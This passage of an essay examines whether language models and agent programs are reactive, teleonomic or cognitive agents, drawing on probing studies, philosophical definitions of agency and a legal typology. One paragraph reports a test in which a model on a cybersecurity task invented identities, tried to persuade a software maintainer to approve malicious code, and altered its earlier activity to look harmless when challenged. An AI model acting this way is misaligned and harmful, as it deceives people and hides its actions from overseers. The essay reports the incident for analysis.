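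Arghal and colleagues used probes on the network's activity to reconstruct a rough map of the maze. The probes identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the player and the goal within two squares of their real positions, but they were worse at finding walls. The map helped explain the model's mistakes, because 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the reconstructed one. Some of these matches must be luck, as there are only four possible moves. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real maze slightly better than they fitted the map.

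Plans were harder to find. The best probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time once the model had finished reasoning. The best accuracy for an exact sequence of five moves was 7.3%, using activity from before the model had reasoned. Random guessing would get all five moves right about 0.1% of the time, but routes often continue in a straight line, so a crude guess might do better.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the Sokoban network, where changing a stored plan changed the route. When Arghal and colleagues altered the network's activity at a single layer, in places where their probes could read the map, the moves stayed the same. Only changes across all the layers at once had an effect. The complete maze was also in the model's input at every step, so although the map is a representation, it doesn't show that the model could use the map without the maze in its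 input.

An agent program can also keep a plan in its text. If it writes "get the key first" and acts on the note 20 steps later, the note works as a decoupled representation, even if the network itself holds no plan. A researcher can test this by editing the note. The test is necessary because models don't always do what they write. In one of Menon and colleagues' experiments, agents had to switch their goal from low emissions back to profit after a certain point. Most recognised the change and put new money into profitable shares, but many didn't sell the low-emission shares they already had.

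These results put a capable agent program at the cognitive level for many tasks, because it can use a plan or a stated goal in many ways and change course when either changes. The classification is less certain for a model writing a single answer, and it depends on finding plans like those in the rhyming verse. A network producing one token has no feedback, so it can't be teleonomic, but it may contain a detailed map. It is closest to Ferber's "module", an agent with representations and no goal.

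### Two opposing verdicts

Some philosophers would reject this classification as too generous to machines. In *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) conclude that current language models are not agents. According to Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Barandiaran and Almendros apply much the same three conditions that Dodig-Crnkovic and Burgin list for living things: individuality, the system's own norms, and active regulation of its exchanges with its surroundings.

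An agent program arguably meets the last condition, since it determines when to run a command and what to do with the result. Like a thermostat, it fails the other two because people decide what belongs to the program and what counts as success.

The experiments on goal drift give this view some support. A bacterium can't adopt another cell's goals by receiving a record of what that cell did, because its goals depend on how its body works. Several language models did adopt GPT-4o-mini's goals in roughly this way. But GPT-5.1 resisted, and people also adopt other people's goals, sometimes without noticing, so being easy to influence is poor evidence that a system has no goals.

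Other definitions of an agent do not mention life or self-maintenance. Fourie cites the philosopher Christian List, who says an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. List applies this definition to firms, courts and states, and thinks electronic systems could qualify too. Leonard Dung treats agency as a combination of goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality, which a system can have to different degrees.

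List's definition is close to the cognitive level as defined here, and an agent program with a clear task seems to satisfy it. The weakest part of the case is the motivational state. A stated goal guides the agent's work, but Zhou and Ackerman's models didn't work any harder for the outcomes they ranked higher. Someone who accepts List's definition could reply that the goal in the prompt is the motivational state, and that the rankings are only the model's answers to questions.

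According to Wu, both sides face the difficulty that a network can compress regularities in its training text into a very complex code without using any part of the code as a representation. For a state to be used as a representation, later processing must respond to what the state is about, not only to its position among other states in the code. Finding a map with a probe doesn't show which it responds to. The rhyming experiment is better evidence, because altering the state changed the line in a way that fitted what the state stood for.

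### Cognition without a teleonomic base

In an animal, planning depends on older control loops that keep the body fed, upright and at the right temperature. The robot ReaCog was built in the same order, with a planner that takes over only when its walking controllers run into a problem. Language models were built in the opposite order. Training first produced a network that could represent many things, and engineers then added a harness to give it feedback and a prompt to give it a goal.

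Ferber's database showed that the levels needn't build on one another, and the bare network may be a more striking case. If the planned rhymes and board positions are real representations, the network has cognitive traits without a teleonomic level. Hegelich and colleagues, who work mostly for an AI company with a rival design, likewise argue that a language model has no mechanism for generating its own goals.

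A language model can still be reactive even though all its representations came from training, a feedback loop that corrects towards an end state. As with programs that learn from reward, that loop usually ends before anyone uses the model. The knee-jerk reflex is likewise reactive, although evolution shaped it.

A base may also exist but be hard to see. Training gives chatbots lasting tendencies, such as avoiding harm, that don't depend on the user's prompt. Zhou and Ackerman's result with harmful prizes may reflect one of these tendencies. To count as teleonomic, a tendency would have to correct for disturbances. Refusing a harmful request is not enough, because a simple trigger could produce the refusal. A better test would insert a harmful sentence into a half-written answer and check whether the model steers the rest of the answer back.

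Agent programs lack this base more in their history than in how they work now, because the harness gives them feedback. That history may still explain their mixture of strengths and weaknesses. An agent that can state the right goal and choose the right new shares, but leaves the wrong old ones in place, is better at representing its goal than at keeping to it. One would expect the reverse in an animal whose basic loops work. This explanation is only a hypothesis. The weakness may also not last, since Singh and colleagues found that training on changed surroundings improved agents' ability to adapt.

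### A typology of agency from August 2026

Fourie classifies agency by whether it is legal or moral, individual or collective, and human or non-human. These distinctions have little to do with feedback or representation. Fourie calls three of the eight possible combinations conventional, including the adult who can sign a contract and the company that can be sued. Three more are contested, such as the moral responsibility of a whole nation. An AI system would belong in the last two, individual non-human agency in law and in morality, which Fourie calls controversial.

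The typology and the three levels can classify the same thing very differently. A company is a legal agent whether or not it has representations in the sense used here, while a chess program that plans its moves may be cognitive but has no legal standing. The levels describe how a system controls what it does, whereas legal agency depends on whether the law lets the system's actions create or change rights and duties. Fourie mainly argues that lawmakers could recognise an AI system as a legal agent without deciding that it is a moral one.

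Both schemes bear on instrumental goals, which a system adopts because they help it achieve its assigned goal. Fourie recounts a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 worked on a cybersecurity task. It researched the people who maintained a piece of software, invented several identities and tried to persuade a maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Nobody had programmed these steps, so it is hard to say that the designers chose them.

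The incident looks cognitive under the three-level scheme because the agent chose actions for their effect on what other people would believe. Its response to the challenge also suggests that it used feedback. But Fourie calls the incident anecdotal evidence, and a single story can't rule out that the model was following a pattern from its training text.

### Consciousness and moral status

Placing a system at the cognitive level doesn't show that it feels anything. ReaCog meets the criterion while it tests movements on its body model, and hardly anyone would conclude that it is conscious. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues published a list of indicators of consciousness drawn from several scientific theories, and they developed the approach further in 2025. Agency is only one of their indicators. An agent program that learns from feedback and balances competing goals would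 meet it, but the bare network would not.

Fourie describes Manuel Velasquez's argument that only a conscious mind has intentions in the full sense, and that companies have only "as if" intentions. If the same is true of machines, tests of planning and devaluation can't show that an agent program really intends anything. They can still show which states guide its actions, and that is enough to classify it at one of the three levels.

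Moral status is a separate question, because a being can deserve protection without being responsible for what it does. A newborn, for example, has rights long before it can plan or sign a contract. So even if a language model fails the tests for agency, it might still be possible to harm it. For Barandiaran and Almendros, the model's lack of needs of its own counts against it being an agent, and also makes it hard to say what would be good or bad for it. The model's stated preferences are weak evidence of what is good or bad for it, since Zhou and Ackerman found that those preferences did not affect how well it worked.

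Anyone who thinks language models might have moral status also has to say which system has it. If moral status depends on agency, the best candidate is the running agent program, because the network alone has no feedback. But a user can change the program's goal with one sentence, and engineers can replace the network while keeping the program's notes, or run the same network in a thousand programs at once. It isn't obvious which of these changes would end one subject and begin another, or whether there was ever a subject there.
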